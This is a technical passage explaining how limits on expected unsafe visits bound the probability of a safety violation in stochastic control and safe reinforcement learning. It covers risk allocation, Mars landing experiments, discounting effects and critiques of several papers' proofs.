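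One test requires a vehicle to reach a target region within 15 steps with probability 60%. The two tied policies succeed 64.04% and 51.72% of the time, at costs of 13.57 and 10.45. Using the more reliable policy on about 67% of runs and the other on the rest gives a success rate of exactly 60% at a cost of 12.55.

### What the experiments found

Schmid and colleagues (2023) compare the flag with the per-step penalty of Ono and colleagues, which adds λ to the cost for every unsafe step instead of once per run. In one test, a controller steers a vehicle that moves at constant speed while noise disturbs its position. They tuned both methods to keep the vehicle safe on 90% of runs. The average cost was 7,260 with the flag, about 4% lower than the 7,580 with the per-step penalty. The per-step penalty makes the vehicle leave the unsafe set as fast as it can, whereas the flag adds no further penalty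 after the first violation, so the vehicle takes the lowest-cost route from there.

The gap was wider when the unsafe set was in the middle of the map, where costs are lowest. At a required safety of 60%, the flag policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the policy of Ono and colleagues. Part of this difference arises because Ono and colleagues estimate risk by the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the probability of a violation. At a required safety of 10%, the cost was 4,113 with that estimate, 3,330 with the true probability but still a penalty per step, and 1,522 with the flag. A 90% chance of violation would be unacceptable in most applications, though, and the three costs get closer together as the required safety rises.

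The gain was smaller in a fishery model, where the aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more with probability 75%. A stock below that level almost never recovers. Ono and colleagues' full method finds no acceptable policy here because its risk estimate is too pessimistic, so Schmid and colleagues combined the per-step charge with their own way of measuring safety. The catch was 130.13 units with the flag and 121.69 without it, a gain of 7%.

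These policies are optimal for a grid that approximates the continuous system, but they can be less safe on the continuous system itself. In the 2024 paper, Schmid and colleagues divided a square map into 11 × 11 positions, with 12 possible actions, and required 90% safety over 15 steps. On the grid, the optimal policy was safe exactly 90% of the time at a cost of 3.63, whereas the safest possible policy reached 94.70% at a cost of 11.87. In 10,000 simulations of the continuous system, the optimal policy was safe only 86.35% of the time. Violations were therefore over a third more frequent than the limit allows, and with that many simulations the shortfall can't be sampling error. To compensate, a user could set a stricter limit or use a finer grid.

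### Counting up to a budget

A budgeted chance constraint needs a visit counter instead of the flag. The counter takes the values 0 to d and "over budget", and a cost of 1 applies only at the step where it moves from d to "over budget". The expected cumulative cost is then P(N > d), so limiting it to δ gives exactly P(N ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

The counter has d + 2 values, so it multiplies the number of states by d + 2. With d = 0 the counter is the flag, and with d = 3 the factor is five. The Mars landing problem, with four million states per step, would grow to 20 million for d = 3 and 408 million for d = 100. Only the "over budget" copy of the states does not depend on λ, so each new λ requires a pass over up to d + 1 copies, whereas the flag requires a pass over only the safe states.

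The 2024 paper by Schmid and colleagues adds a similar variable for tasks in which the system must reach a target without entering the unsafe set first. The variable has three values, "failed", "still on the way" and "arrived". Their harder test of this kind took 579 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 391 seconds for the 90% safety problem.

### What an exact solution requires

The equality between expected flag cost and P(N ≥ 1) holds for any system and any policy. Finding the best policy by these methods takes more:

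- **Known dynamics.** The recursions use the transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a). In the 2024 tests, a simulator supplied them: Schmid and colleagues estimated the probabilities for each position and action from 400 simulated steps.
- **Full observation.** The agent has to see the state, and also whether a violation has happened. A robot that can't detect water has no way to update z.
- **A small enough state space.** As in the Mars landing problem, each added position or velocity multiplies the number of grid points.

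The last condition is the most restrictive in robotics, where a state can easily include a dozen positions and velocities. To avoid this condition, Schmid and colleagues suggest writing the value function J as a weighted sum of a few chosen functions, so that the linear programs solve for the weights instead of a value per state. The answer would no longer be exact, and their experiments use only grids.

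### Tasks that never end

Over an infinite horizon, the joint chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering the unsafe set. Random noise can make every limit below 100% impossible to meet. This happens if, from any safe state and whatever the controller does, the chance of a violation at the next step is at least some fixed p > 0. The probability of staying safe then shrinks towards zero on longer runs, as Policy A's chance of staying dry does.

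Normally distributed noise of constant strength has this effect whenever the safe set is bounded. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor whose walls are five standard deviations of the noise from the centre line, and its controller returns it exactly to the centre at every step. Noise carries it into a wall with a probability of about 6 in 10 million per step. The robot meets a 95% safety requirement for about 89,000 steps, or roughly a day at one step per second, but its chance of staying safe for ten million steps is 0.3%.

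However, some systems with unbounded noise can still satisfy the constraint forever. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, an August 2026 paper by Cordiano, He and De Schutter, gives the example of noise that fades as the system approaches its target. Suppose the expected squared distance from the target starts at 4 and at least halves at every step, and every unsafe state is at least 10 units away, a squared distance of 100. By Markov's inequality, the chance of being unsafe at step t is at most 4 · 0.5ᵗ / 100. Adding these bounds over all steps shows that the chance of ever being unsafe is at most 8%, which is within a limit of δ = 10%.

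To optimise under such a limit, Cordiano and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to the first violation, as in the finite case. A run has at most one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to the probability of ever violating. They also add the current discount weight γᵗ to the state, because the best action can depend on it. Only the cost they minimise is discounted, so the violation cost becomes larger relative to the remaining cost as time passes.

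The theory assumes that the model is known, the dynamics and costs are continuous, the costs are bounded, and the safe set and the set of actions are closed and bounded. It also assumes that the system almost never lands exactly on the boundary of the safe set, and that at least one policy meets the limit with a margin. Under these conditions, replacing the constraint with a penalty on violations, weighted by a multiplier λ, gives the same optimal value as the original problem. The algorithm searches for λ by raising it when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below.

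Cordiano and colleagues also claim that this search converges, without mixing, to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and meets the limit. But their proof assumes that the risks of the successive policies converge. In the memory example with δ = 28%, the risks would not converge. λ would stay close to 1 while the search switched between a policy with 10% risk and one with 100% risk, neither of which is optimal. The claim holds when the best trade-offs form a curve without straight segments. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) studies a related problem, reaching a target over unlimited time while limiting the chance of entering hazardous states. It finds that a lottery over policies can be necessary, and that in some instances the lottery achieves an optimum that no safe policy with the same rule at every step can match.

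The dynamics are known in Cordiano and colleagues' paper, so the "learning" in its title refers to approximating value functions. One neural network estimates the cost after a violation, when only performance counts, and another estimates the combined cost before a violation for a range of λ values. Both are trained in advance, so during a run the controller only looks one step ahead, which takes 0.01 seconds.

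They tested this on a vehicle that must get past a rectangular obstacle with at most a 10% chance of ever hitting it. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, at an average cost of 528.3. A model predictive controller, which replans over a short horizon at every step, hit it in 17% of runs at a cost of 672.0 and took 2.94 seconds per decision. It planned against only 25 random samples of the noise, with a cap of ten seconds per decision. More samples would probably have made it safer but slower.

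Results from other starting points were less consistent. Cordiano and colleagues tried 185, with 500 runs from each. The measured risk was within the limit for 168, between 10% and 20% for 11, and above 20% for six, with a maximum of 71%. Some of the 11 may be due to sampling error, because 500 runs measure a 10% risk only to within about three percentage points, but the six above 20% can't be. The limit could have been met from all of these points. The vehicle moves 0.8 units per step and the noise pushes it back by at most 0.3 in any one direction, so it could always have driven away from the obstacle. The excess risk must come from errors in the networks or in the other numerical approximations. The runs lasted only 30 steps, so they don't test the infinite-horizon guarantee beyond that point.

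## How does a limit on expected visits bound the probability of any visit?

If a policy makes at most δ unsafe visits per episode on average, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe visit is also at most δ. The four-line proof holds for any environment and policy. Control engineers used this fact to plan paths and planetary landings under a joint chance constraint, and reinforcement learning researchers later adopted it, because standard optimisation methods can enforce a limit on an average.

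### From the average to the probability

Let A_t be the event that the system is in the unsafe set at step t, and let I_t equal 1 if A_t happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(N ≥ 1) = P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_T)

≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_T)

= E[I₁] + E[I₂] + … + E[I_T]

= E[I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T] = E[N].

The second line uses Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. A run that is unsafe at three different steps contributes once to the probability on the left but three times to the sum on the right, so the sum can't be smaller. The last two lines use the identity from the pond example, that E[N] is the sum of the per-step probabilities.

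If the expected number of visits E[N] is at most δ, then P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ δ, so the policy satisfies the joint chance constraint. This holds even if the steps are dependent or the policy uses memory or randomness. The bound is 10% for both policies A and B, whose true probabilities of at least one visit are 9.56% and 1%. The bound equals the true probability when no run contains more than one visit.

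No limit on E[N] above δ guarantees P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ in general. For example, when δ = 5%, a limit of 0.06 would allow a policy that makes exactly one visit on 6% of runs and none on the rest, which has E[N] = 0.06 and P(N ≥ 1) = 6%.

### Allowing a budget of visits

For a budgeted chance constraint, the same argument uses Markov's inequality. A run that exceeds a budget of d visits contains at least d + 1 of them, and every other run contains at least zero. Therefore

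E[N] ≥ (d + 1) · P(N ≥ d + 1),

and dividing by d + 1 gives P(N > d) ≤ E[N] / (d + 1). If E[N] ≤ δ(d + 1), then P(N ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

If at most δ = 5% of runs may make more than d = 3 visits, it is enough to limit the expected number of visits to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per run. With d = 0, the threshold is δ, as in Boole's bound. No larger threshold is safe in general. For example, a policy that makes four visits on 5.1% of runs and none on the rest averages 0.204 visits and breaks the constraint. The factor d + 1 depends on visits being whole numbers. If a step can have a fractional cost, a run can exceed d by a tiny amount, so the threshold has to drop to δd, or 0.15 here.

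Markov's inequality also gives only a weak guarantee when the limit equals the budget. If E[N] ≤ 3, at most 3/4 of runs can exceed three visits. The robot that spends four steps in the water on three out of four runs reaches this bound.

A probability-one constraint has δ = 0, so the threshold δ(d + 1) is 0 for any budget d. An expected-cost limit can therefore guarantee P(N ≤ 3) = 1 only by forbidding all visits.

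### Why an average is easier to limit

The expected number of visits has the same form as the expected reward, so the same tools apply to both. Let C_t(x) be the expected number of unsafe visits from step t onwards, starting in state x. Under a policy π,

C_t(x) = 1{x is unsafe} + Σ π(a | x) · P(x′ | x, a) · C_{t+1}(x′), where the sum is over actions a and next states x′.

Visits before step t don't appear in this formula, which is why the Lagrangian method can work on the original states.

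Linear programming works too. Let y_t(x, a) be the probability that the system is in state x at step t and takes action a. The expected reward is the sum of r(x, a) · y_t(x, a) over all steps, states and actions, and E[N] is the sum of y_t(x, a) over the unsafe states. Both are linear in y. The only other requirements are that the probabilities are non-negative, match the starting state, and agree from one step to the next:

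Σ y_{t+1}(x′, a) over a = Σ P(x′ | x, a) · y_t(x, a) over x and a.

A standard solver can find the best y. Dividing y_t(x, a) by the total probability of state x at step t then gives the policy. P(N ≥ 1) doesn't fit into this program, because each y_t(x, a) is a probability for a single step.

The violation flag also converts the joint constraint exactly into a sum. The expected-cost limit doesn't need the flag, so the states stay as they are, the agent doesn't have to detect violations while it runs, and existing software works unchanged. Far more software exists for this type of limit than for joint chance constraints. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 23 representative algorithms for limits on expected cumulative cost and only four for joint chance constraints.

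### How control theory came to use the bound

Ono and colleagues trace chance constraints to a 1959 paper by Charnes and Cooper, *Chance-constrained programming*, which introduced optimisation under constraints that must hold with a chosen probability. Miller and Wagner extended the approach to joint constraints in 1965. In the 1970s, researchers in water management combined chance constraints with dynamic programming to decide how much water to release from reservoirs. One of them, Rossman, used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the expected number of failures. According to Ono and colleagues, the early chance-constrained studies were specific to their field and lacked a theoretical justification.

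Boole's inequality became important in model predictive control. Individual chance constraints are easy to handle there if the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed. The planner computes how far the system may stray from its planned path at each step and keeps the path at a safe distance from the boundary. For a risk limit of δ_t at step t, this safety margin is

m_t = σ_t · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ_t),

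where σ_t is the standard deviation of the error towards the boundary and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The noise then drops out, leaving an ordinary path-planning problem with slightly narrower corridors.

For a joint constraint, Blackmore and co-authors limited the probability of violation at each step to δ/T. These limits add up to δ, so Boole's inequality guarantees the joint constraint. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, showed why equal limits reduce performance unnecessarily. They imagine a racing car that may hit a wall with probability at most 0.1% during the whole race. Passing close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver accepts most of the risk at the corners. Ono and Williams call the choice of per-step limits a risk allocation.

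### A two-step example

Suppose a robot passes the pond twice, once at a corner and once on a straight. Its sideways error on each pass is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Each metre of planned distance from the water adds 10 seconds at the corner and 1 second on the straight. The probability that the robot gets wet at all must be at most δ = 5%.

| Allocation | Risk at corner | Risk on straight | Margin at corner | Margin on straight | Time added |
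|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.98 m | 0.98 m | 10.78 s |
| Optimised | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.84 m | 1.36 m | 9.75 s |

Both allocations add up to 5%, so both guarantee the joint constraint, but the optimised one is about a second faster.

A limit on E[N] produces the better allocation without per-step limits because it restricts only the total. If each visit carries a penalty of λ = 51 seconds, the robot can choose its margin at each point separately. At the corner, it minimises 10 seconds per metre of margin plus 51 seconds times the probability of getting wet, and the best margin is 0.84 m. On the straight, where each metre of margin adds 1 second, the best margin is 1.36 m. Because the penalty is the same at every step, a small increase in risk saves the same amount of time per unit of risk everywhere, as an optimal allocation requires.

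Unlike a plan with fixed margins, a policy that observes the state can also take different amounts of risk in different situations. If wind has pushed the robot off course, the policy can accept more or less risk at the next step than it would if the robot were on course, as long as the average risk over all runs stays within δ.

### Improving an allocation step by step

In predictive control, Ono and Williams optimise the allocation with an algorithm called Iterative Risk Allocation. It starts with equal limits and plans the best path with the resulting margins. The path usually touches the margin at only some steps. At the others, the actual risk is below the limit, so the algorithm lowers those limits towards the actual risk and divides the freed risk equally among the steps where the path touches the margin. It then replans and repeats the process until the improvement is negligible.

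In the test problem, an underwater vehicle must follow the sea floor of Monterey Bay as closely as possible for 20 steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Equal allocation gives each step a limit of 0.25%. Suppose the planned path touches the safety margin at four steps, and the risk at the other 16 is practically zero. The parameter α controls how much of its old limit a step with almost no risk keeps. Setting α to 0.3 lowers those 16 limits to 0.075%. This frees 2.8 percentage points, which raises the limit at each of the other four steps from 0.25% to 0.95%. The old path still satisfies all the new limits, so the new plan can't be worse.

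The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best allocation. Later in 2008, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, identified a case in which the allocation problem is convex, so other methods can find the global optimum. This case requires linear dynamics, normally distributed noise, a convex cost, a δ of at most 50%, and safety conditions that each keep the system on one side of a straight boundary. The proof relies on the margin being a convex function of the risk limit. In the pond example, raising the limit from 0.3% to 2.5% narrows the margin by 39 cm, but raising it from 2.5% to 4.7% narrows it by only another 14 cm. The theorem doesn't cover a pond that the robot can pass on either side.

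Equal limits remained common because they can keep the planning problem simple. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) studies controllers that shape the spread of a system's possible states as well as its average path. It reports that previous work on this problem fixed the risk allocation in advance so that a standard convex solver could handle the rest. The paper replaces this with a two-stage method that also optimises the allocation.

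### Dynamic programming with a price on visits

Ono and Williams plan a sequence of actions, whereas Ono and colleagues compute a policy that chooses an action in every state. Their policy minimises expected cost subject to E[N] ≤ δ, which replaces the joint chance constraint. Their first theorem is the Boole argument above.

For a fixed λ, the algorithm adds λ to the cost of every unsafe step and works backwards:

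J_T(x) = ℓ_T(x) + λ · 1{x is unsafe}

J_t(x) = min over a of [ ℓ(x, a) + λ · 1{x is unsafe} + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · J_{t+1}(x′) ].

Here ℓ is the cost of a step and ℓ_T is the cost of the final state. The known starting state incurs no penalty. A similar backward pass, without the minimisation, computes r(λ), the expected number of visits under the resulting policy.

The right λ is the one that maximises the dual function

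q(λ) = J_0(x₀) − λδ,

where x₀ is the starting state. For every λ ≥ 0, q(λ) is a lower bound on the cost of any policy that satisfies E[N] ≤ δ. To see this, write the quantity being minimised as cost + λ(E[N] − δ). For such a policy the second term is zero or negative, so the minimum can't exceed the policy's cost.

For each policy, cost + λ(E[N] − δ) is a straight line in λ, and q is the lowest of these lines at each point. This makes q concave, so any local maximum is global. Its slope at λ is r(λ) − δ, so the maximum is where the expected number of visits, r(λ), crosses δ. Since r(λ) never increases with λ, the algorithm can find this point with a one-dimensional search.

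Like the flag method of Schmid and colleagues, the algorithm first checks whether the policy that ignores safety already meets the limit, and whether any policy can. It then narrows an interval between λ_low, where r(λ) > δ, and λ_high, where r(λ) ≤ δ, until (λ_high − λ_low) · (δ − r(λ_high)) is below a chosen tolerance. It returns the policy for λ_high without mixing it with another policy. If no policy meets the limit on E[N], some policy may still satisfy the joint chance constraint, as in the fishery model.

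Ono and colleagues choose each trial value of λ with Brent's method, which combines interval halving with interpolation. To reach an accuracy of ε, halving needs a number of rounds proportional to log₂(1/ε), while the usual subgradient method, which takes small steps along the slope of q, needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.001, these expressions are about 10 and one million.

The returned policy costs at most λ_high · (δ − r(λ_high)) more than the best policy under the limit on E[N]. This amount is the penalty per visit times the unused risk. The bound holds because q(λ_high) is a lower bound on the best policy's cost, and the returned policy's cost exceeds q(λ_high) by exactly this amount. The comparison doesn't include policies that satisfy the joint chance constraint but exceed the limit on E[N].

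### Landing on Mars and the Moon

The Mars test models a landing in three stages. The lander can shift its projected landing point by up to 3,000 m during entry, 20 m during powered descent and 6 m in a final manoeuvre to avoid hazards. Each correction has a random error, with three standard deviations equal to 500 m, 10 m and 2 m. The unsafe set consists of steep slopes and rocks in satellite data of a real site, East Margaritifer. The cost is the distance a rover must drive after landing to visit a given number of nine science targets.

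| Limit δ | λ (metres per failure) | Computed risk | Expected drive | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 0.005 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter adds less than 8 m to the drive, or 1.2%. At the 0.1% limit, where the landing target changes from site D to site E, leaving some of the allowed risk unused lengthens the drive by at most 0.67 m. With randomly placed targets and a 0.1% limit, the search took 16 rounds on average.

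Ono and colleagues also checked the error bound on a version with only the entry stage, where a computer can try all four million landing targets. The policy's excess cost never exceeded the bound in 100 runs, and the policy was exactly optimal in 24 of them.

These results test the search for λ more than they test Boole's inequality. A lander touches down once, so if only its final position can count as a failure, as the set-up suggests, N is at most 1 and E[N] equals the probability of failure.

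The path-planning problem is a better test of the inequality because a vehicle can be inside an obstacle at any of 50 steps. Under a 10% limit, the planned path runs through a narrow gap between obstacles. Under limits of 1% and 0.1%, it runs through a wider gap, and under a 0.01% limit it takes an even longer route. On one map with a 10% limit, the policy's expected number of visits was 0.087 per run, and it failed on 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. Over 100 random maps, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the average planned path by about 6%.

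In a lunar landing problem, the planner also chooses the trajectory from Earth. Slower trajectories can arrive at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where the lander may come down. With a risk limit of 10% and at most ten days for the journey, the best arrival angle was 40° and the expected drive to two targets was 676.5 m. Allowing 100 days at the same risk limit made a 73° arrival possible and shortened the expected drive by 28 m, to 648.5 m.

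### The bound in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers were using the inequality by 2020. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) gives the same derivation and attributes the approach to earlier methods. Peng, Mu and colleagues say the approach is popular because the cost is additive, but criticise it as too cautious. In their car-following test, a learner that used the bound was safe on 99.72% of runs when only 90% was required.

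Wachi and colleagues (2023) prove in Lemma C.1 that a limit on expected unsafe visits is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint, and they credit the argument to Ono and colleagues. Their expected-cost problem allows a discount factor, but the proof uses the undiscounted sum. With discounting, the same threshold δ no longer guarantees the joint constraint.

The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues restates the result as Theorem 2, with the discount factor explicitly set to 1. However, the theorem replaces the joint chance constraint with a separate limit on expected cost at each step, while the proof again uses a limit on the sum. The theorem still holds if the per-step limits add up to at most δ, because E[N] is then at most δ. Such limits fix the risk allocation in advance, so they can exclude good policies that a limit on the sum would accept. In the two-step example,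 limits of 2.5% at each point rule out the faster plan, which has risks of 4.7% and 0.3%.

The survey treats the limit on the sum as a special case of per-step limits by setting each one to what remains of the total. If δ = 5% and a policy has a 1% risk at each of the first three steps, it may have a risk of up to 2% at the fourth. These per-step limits are no stricter than the limit on the sum, but the limit at the fourth step depends on the policy's earlier behaviour, so a designer can't set it beforehand.

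The 2023 paper uses a similar conversion to turn the expected-visit limit into Wachi and colleagues' generalized safe exploration problem, where the agent must satisfy a changing safety limit at every step with probability one. They consider this a "promising and realistic approach" to joint chance constraints because a limit on a single step is easier to handle than one on a whole trajectory. But the agent must still track how much of δ its policy has used by each step. This requires calculating the probability of earlier visits from a model or estimating it from many episodes, and updating the result whenever the policy changes.

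## How much does the approximation give up, and when does its guarantee fail?

A limit of δ on expected visits to the unsafe set can be far stricter than the joint chance constraint it replaces if the system tends to stay there for a long time after entering. The guarantee holds only if every visit counts in full and the limit is below one visit per episode. Many learning algorithms don't meet the first condition because they give late visits less weight, and some benchmark experiments don't meet the second because they allow dozens of visits per episode.

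### Visits per unsafe run

Episodes without an unsafe visit add nothing to the average, so the whole of E[N] comes from the others:

E[N] = P(N = 0) × 0 + P(N ≥ 1) × E[N given N ≥ 1] = P(N ≥ 1) × m,

where m is the average number of visits in episodes that have at least one. It lies between 1 and T. The true probability of a violation is therefore E[N]/m, and Boole's inequality overstates it by exactly the factor m.

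The ratio m is about 1.05 (0.10/0.0956) for Policy A and 10 for Policy B. Under a limit of E[N] ≤ 0.05, a policy with the same m as B can drive into the pond on at most 0.5% of runs, although the operator would have accepted 5%.

The bound is nearly exact when violations are rare and brief. If violations at different steps are independent, P(N ≥ 1) is at least 1 − e^(−E[N]), which is 4.88% for E[N] = 0.05, so at most about 2.5% of the allowed risk goes unused, however long the episode is. Ono and colleagues' path-planning test is close to this case, with an m of about 1.08.

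The bound is loose when the robot stays in the pond for many steps. If it has a 10% chance of climbing out at each step, it stays for ten steps on average, so m is about 10 in a long enough episode. If it can't get out at all and falls in at a random step of a 1,000-step episode, m is about 500. The limit E[N] ≤ 0.05 then allows it to fall in on one run in 10,000, whereas the joint chance constraint allows one run in 20. Separate visits in the same run have the same effect as one long stay, because m includes every step in the pond, consecutive or not.

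A designer who can prove a lower bound on m can raise the limit by that factor. If every stay in the pond lasts at least four steps, then m ≥ 4 and a limit of 4δ = 0.20 still guarantees P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 5%. (The count would have to continue for three steps after the episode ends, since a robot that falls in at the last step would otherwise contribute only one visit.) But m depends on both the policy and the environment, so the bound has to hold for every policy the learner might choose, and measuring m under an earlier policy doesn't establish that.

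### What the looseness costs

In the example where a gust blows the robot into the water on 10% of runs, the gust alone brings E[N] to its limit of 10%. The robot can therefore never wade and earns nothing, whereas the joint chance constraint at δ = 10% allows an expected reward of 0.1. In the fishery model, a depleted stock almost never recovers, so one violation leads to a visit at nearly every remaining step. If 50 of the 100 steps remain on average, a limit of 0.25 visits allows depletion on only 0.5% of runs instead of 25%. Such a limit can leave no acceptable policy.

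The approximation can also favour the policy with the higher probability of violation. Suppose the robot can take a slow route, on which it wets its wheels for one step on 4% of runs, or a fast route, on which it gets stuck in the pond for ten steps on 1% of runs. With δ = 5%, both routes satisfy the joint chance constraint, and the fast one is both quicker and less likely to lead into the water. But its expected number of visits is 0.10, so a limit of 0.05 prevents the robot from always taking it. A learner that randomises between the routes can take the fast one on at most one run in six. As with Policies A and B, whether it is right to favour the slow route depends on how water damages the robot.

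Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to the same averaging from the opposite side. They worry that a limit on expected cost treats rare, severe violations as equal to frequent, mild ones, and can encourage riskier behaviour. They propose a metric based on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. How clearly this metric separates A from B depends on which runs are averaged. Over all runs, the longest unsafe stretch has a mean of 0.097 steps under A and 0.10 under B. Over only the runs that contain a violation, the means are 1.01 and 10.

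Two ordinary constrained problems can show how much reward is at stake without solving the exact one. Let R(ξ) be the highest expected reward under E[N] ≤ ξ, and let R* be the highest under P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. Then

R(δ) ≤ R* ≤ R(Tδ).

The left inequality follows from Boole's bound, and the right one holds because an episode contains at most T visits. If the two outer values are close, the approximation gives up little.

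In Ono and colleagues' path-planning tests, an episode has 50 steps, so a policy with a 0.01% risk of violation makes at most 0.005 visits to unsafe states on average, which is within the looser limit of 1% (0.01 visits). Loosening the limit from 0.01% to 1% shortened the average planned path by only about 6%, so an exact solution at 0.01% would probably have shortened it by no more than that. This comparison is much less useful for long episodes. With T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the policy could average up to 50 visits, a limit that may barely restrict it.

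All of these losses occur because the cost counts later visits in a run that has already violated the constraint, so counting only the first visit eliminates them.

### Late visits count for less

Most reinforcement learning algorithms work with discounted sums. If the cost has a discount factor γ, the constraint limits

D = E[γI₁ + γ²I₂ + … + γᵀI_T],

so a visit at step t counts as only γᵗ of a visit. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 299 counts as slightly less than 0.05. A policy that drives the robot into the pond at step 299 of every single run therefore satisfies D ≤ 5%.

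Whether a learner benefits from postponing risk depends on how the reward is discounted. If the reward has no discount, taking a risky shortcut later lowers its discounted cost without reducing its reward. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, postponing the shortcut shrinks both equally, so the incentive to postpone is weaker. In both cases, a task in which the danger comes late gets much less protection than δ suggests.

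Let w be the average weight of an unsafe visit under a given policy, so that D = w · E[N]. Combining this with the identity above gives

P(N ≥ 1) = D / (w · m).

A discounted limit of δ therefore keeps a policy's risk within δ whenever w · m is at least 1. Policy B has w = 0.95 and m = 10, so its repeated visits more than make up for the discount. If every violation is a single visit at step 100, w = 0.37 and m = 1, which gives the earlier figure of 13.7% under a 5% limit. Discounting understates the risk and counting repeated visits overstates it, which may be one reason why discounted limits often look safe in experiments. A designer can't rely on these errors to cancel, because the constraint doesn't control w or m.

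Lemma C.1 in the 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues is stated for discounted limits, but its proof doesn't cover them. The policy that enters the pond at step 299 is a counterexample when γ is below 1 and both constraints use the same threshold. The paper's main safety theorem concerns limits at individual steps, so it doesn't depend on the lemma.

The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues corrects the claim by restricting it to γ = 1, but its definition of the expected-visit problem allows only discount factors below 1. The survey also uses a weaker definition of a conservative approximation, which requires only that each joint chance constraint be implied by some constraint of the replacement type. Discounted constraints meet this definition because a small enough threshold always exists, but the definition doesn't specify that threshold, which an engineer needs to know.

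### A guarantee without numbers

Shen and colleagues replace their sliding-window constraint on the next T steps with a limit on a discounted sum over the entire future. They try to justify this replacement with Theorem 5, which states that limiting the sum to δ guarantees the original constraint for large enough γ and small enough T.

The argument compares two errors. Discounting undercounts visits inside the window, and the infinite sum includes visits after the window, which the original constraint ignores. If the later visits add at least as much as discounting removes, the discounted sum is at least the expected number of visits in the window. By Boole's inequality, that expected number is at least the probability of any visit in the window, so a limit on the discounted sum also limits this probability. Raising γ towards 1 reduces the undercount and gives later visits more weight. Shortening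 the window has a similar effect.

The proof treats the contribution of later visits to unsafe states as always positive, which requires every policy to have some risk of such visits. But a policy can take one risk and be safe ever after. Suppose the only danger is in one safe state, from which the robot enters the pond at the next step with probability p, gets out immediately and never returns. The discounted sum is γp, so a limit of δ permits p = δ/γ, which is above δ for every γ below 1. If the learner can choose p freely, no discount factor below 1 makes the theorem true. The assumption is more plausible when noise can cause a violation at any time, as it can in many physical systems.

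The error is small for short windows, because the probability of a violation within T steps can't exceed δ/γᵀ. Shen and colleagues use a safety discount factor of γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With a limit of δ = 5%, the probability of a violation is then at most 5.3% within ten steps and 5.8% within 30.

They acknowledge that Theorem 5 gives no explicit way to choose γ for a given T, and recommend a value close to 1. That advice conflicts with another of their results. Theorem 8, which covers constraints estimated from N sampled steps, guarantees a safe policy with probability greater than

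1 − exp(−2N · (margin)² · (1 − γ)²),

where the margin is the amount by which the learner tightens its limit. With a margin of 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the guarantee reaches 95% only at about 600 million samples. At γ = 0.9 it takes about 1.5 million, but then the discount is much steeper.

### An explicit correction

Mestres and colleagues work out how much protection a discounted limit gives over a whole episode. They number the states from 0 to T and charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one. The discounted total of these charges must not exceed zero on average. Moving the constant to the other side gives

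E[Σ γᵗI_t] ≤ (δ/(T + 1)) · Σ γᵗ, with both sums running from t = 0 to T.

The right-hand side is δ times the average discount weight. For δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, it is 0.032, so this limit is stricter than using δ itself.

Their proof adds one step to Boole's inequality. No visit has a weight below γᵀ, so the undiscounted number of visits is at most γ^(−T) times the discounted one. Therefore

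P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ · κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ).

The factor κ is 1 when γ = 1 and exceeds 1 for smaller γ. Mestres and colleagues restore the original guarantee by dividing the constant δ/(T + 1) by κ. The constraint then simplifies to E[Σ γᵗI_t] ≤ δγᵀ. They credit the γ = 1 case to earlier work by Paternain and co-authors.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the numbers are:

| Last step T | κ | Guaranteed bound on P(N ≥ 1) | Discounted limit that restores 5% |
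|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 5.3% | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 8.6% | 0.018 |
| 300 | 6.4 | 32% | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 2,314 | none | 0.0000022 |

The bound can't be tightened without more information about the policy. At T = 100, for example, a policy that enters the pond only at the last step, on 8.6% of runs, exactly meets the limit in the uncorrected constraint. Beyond about 450 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. At T = 1,000, the robot could spend the last 77 steps of every run in the pond and still satisfy the constraint.

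The correction restores the guarantee by treating every visit as if it came at the end, where the weight is lowest. At T = 1,000, a policy whose violations all come at the start may therefore violate on only two runs in a million. An engineer who wants a 5% limit over 1,000 steps would do better to leave the cost undiscounted or choose a discount factor much closer to 1. At γ = 0.9998, κ is about 1.11, so the uncorrected constraint guarantees a risk below 5.6%.

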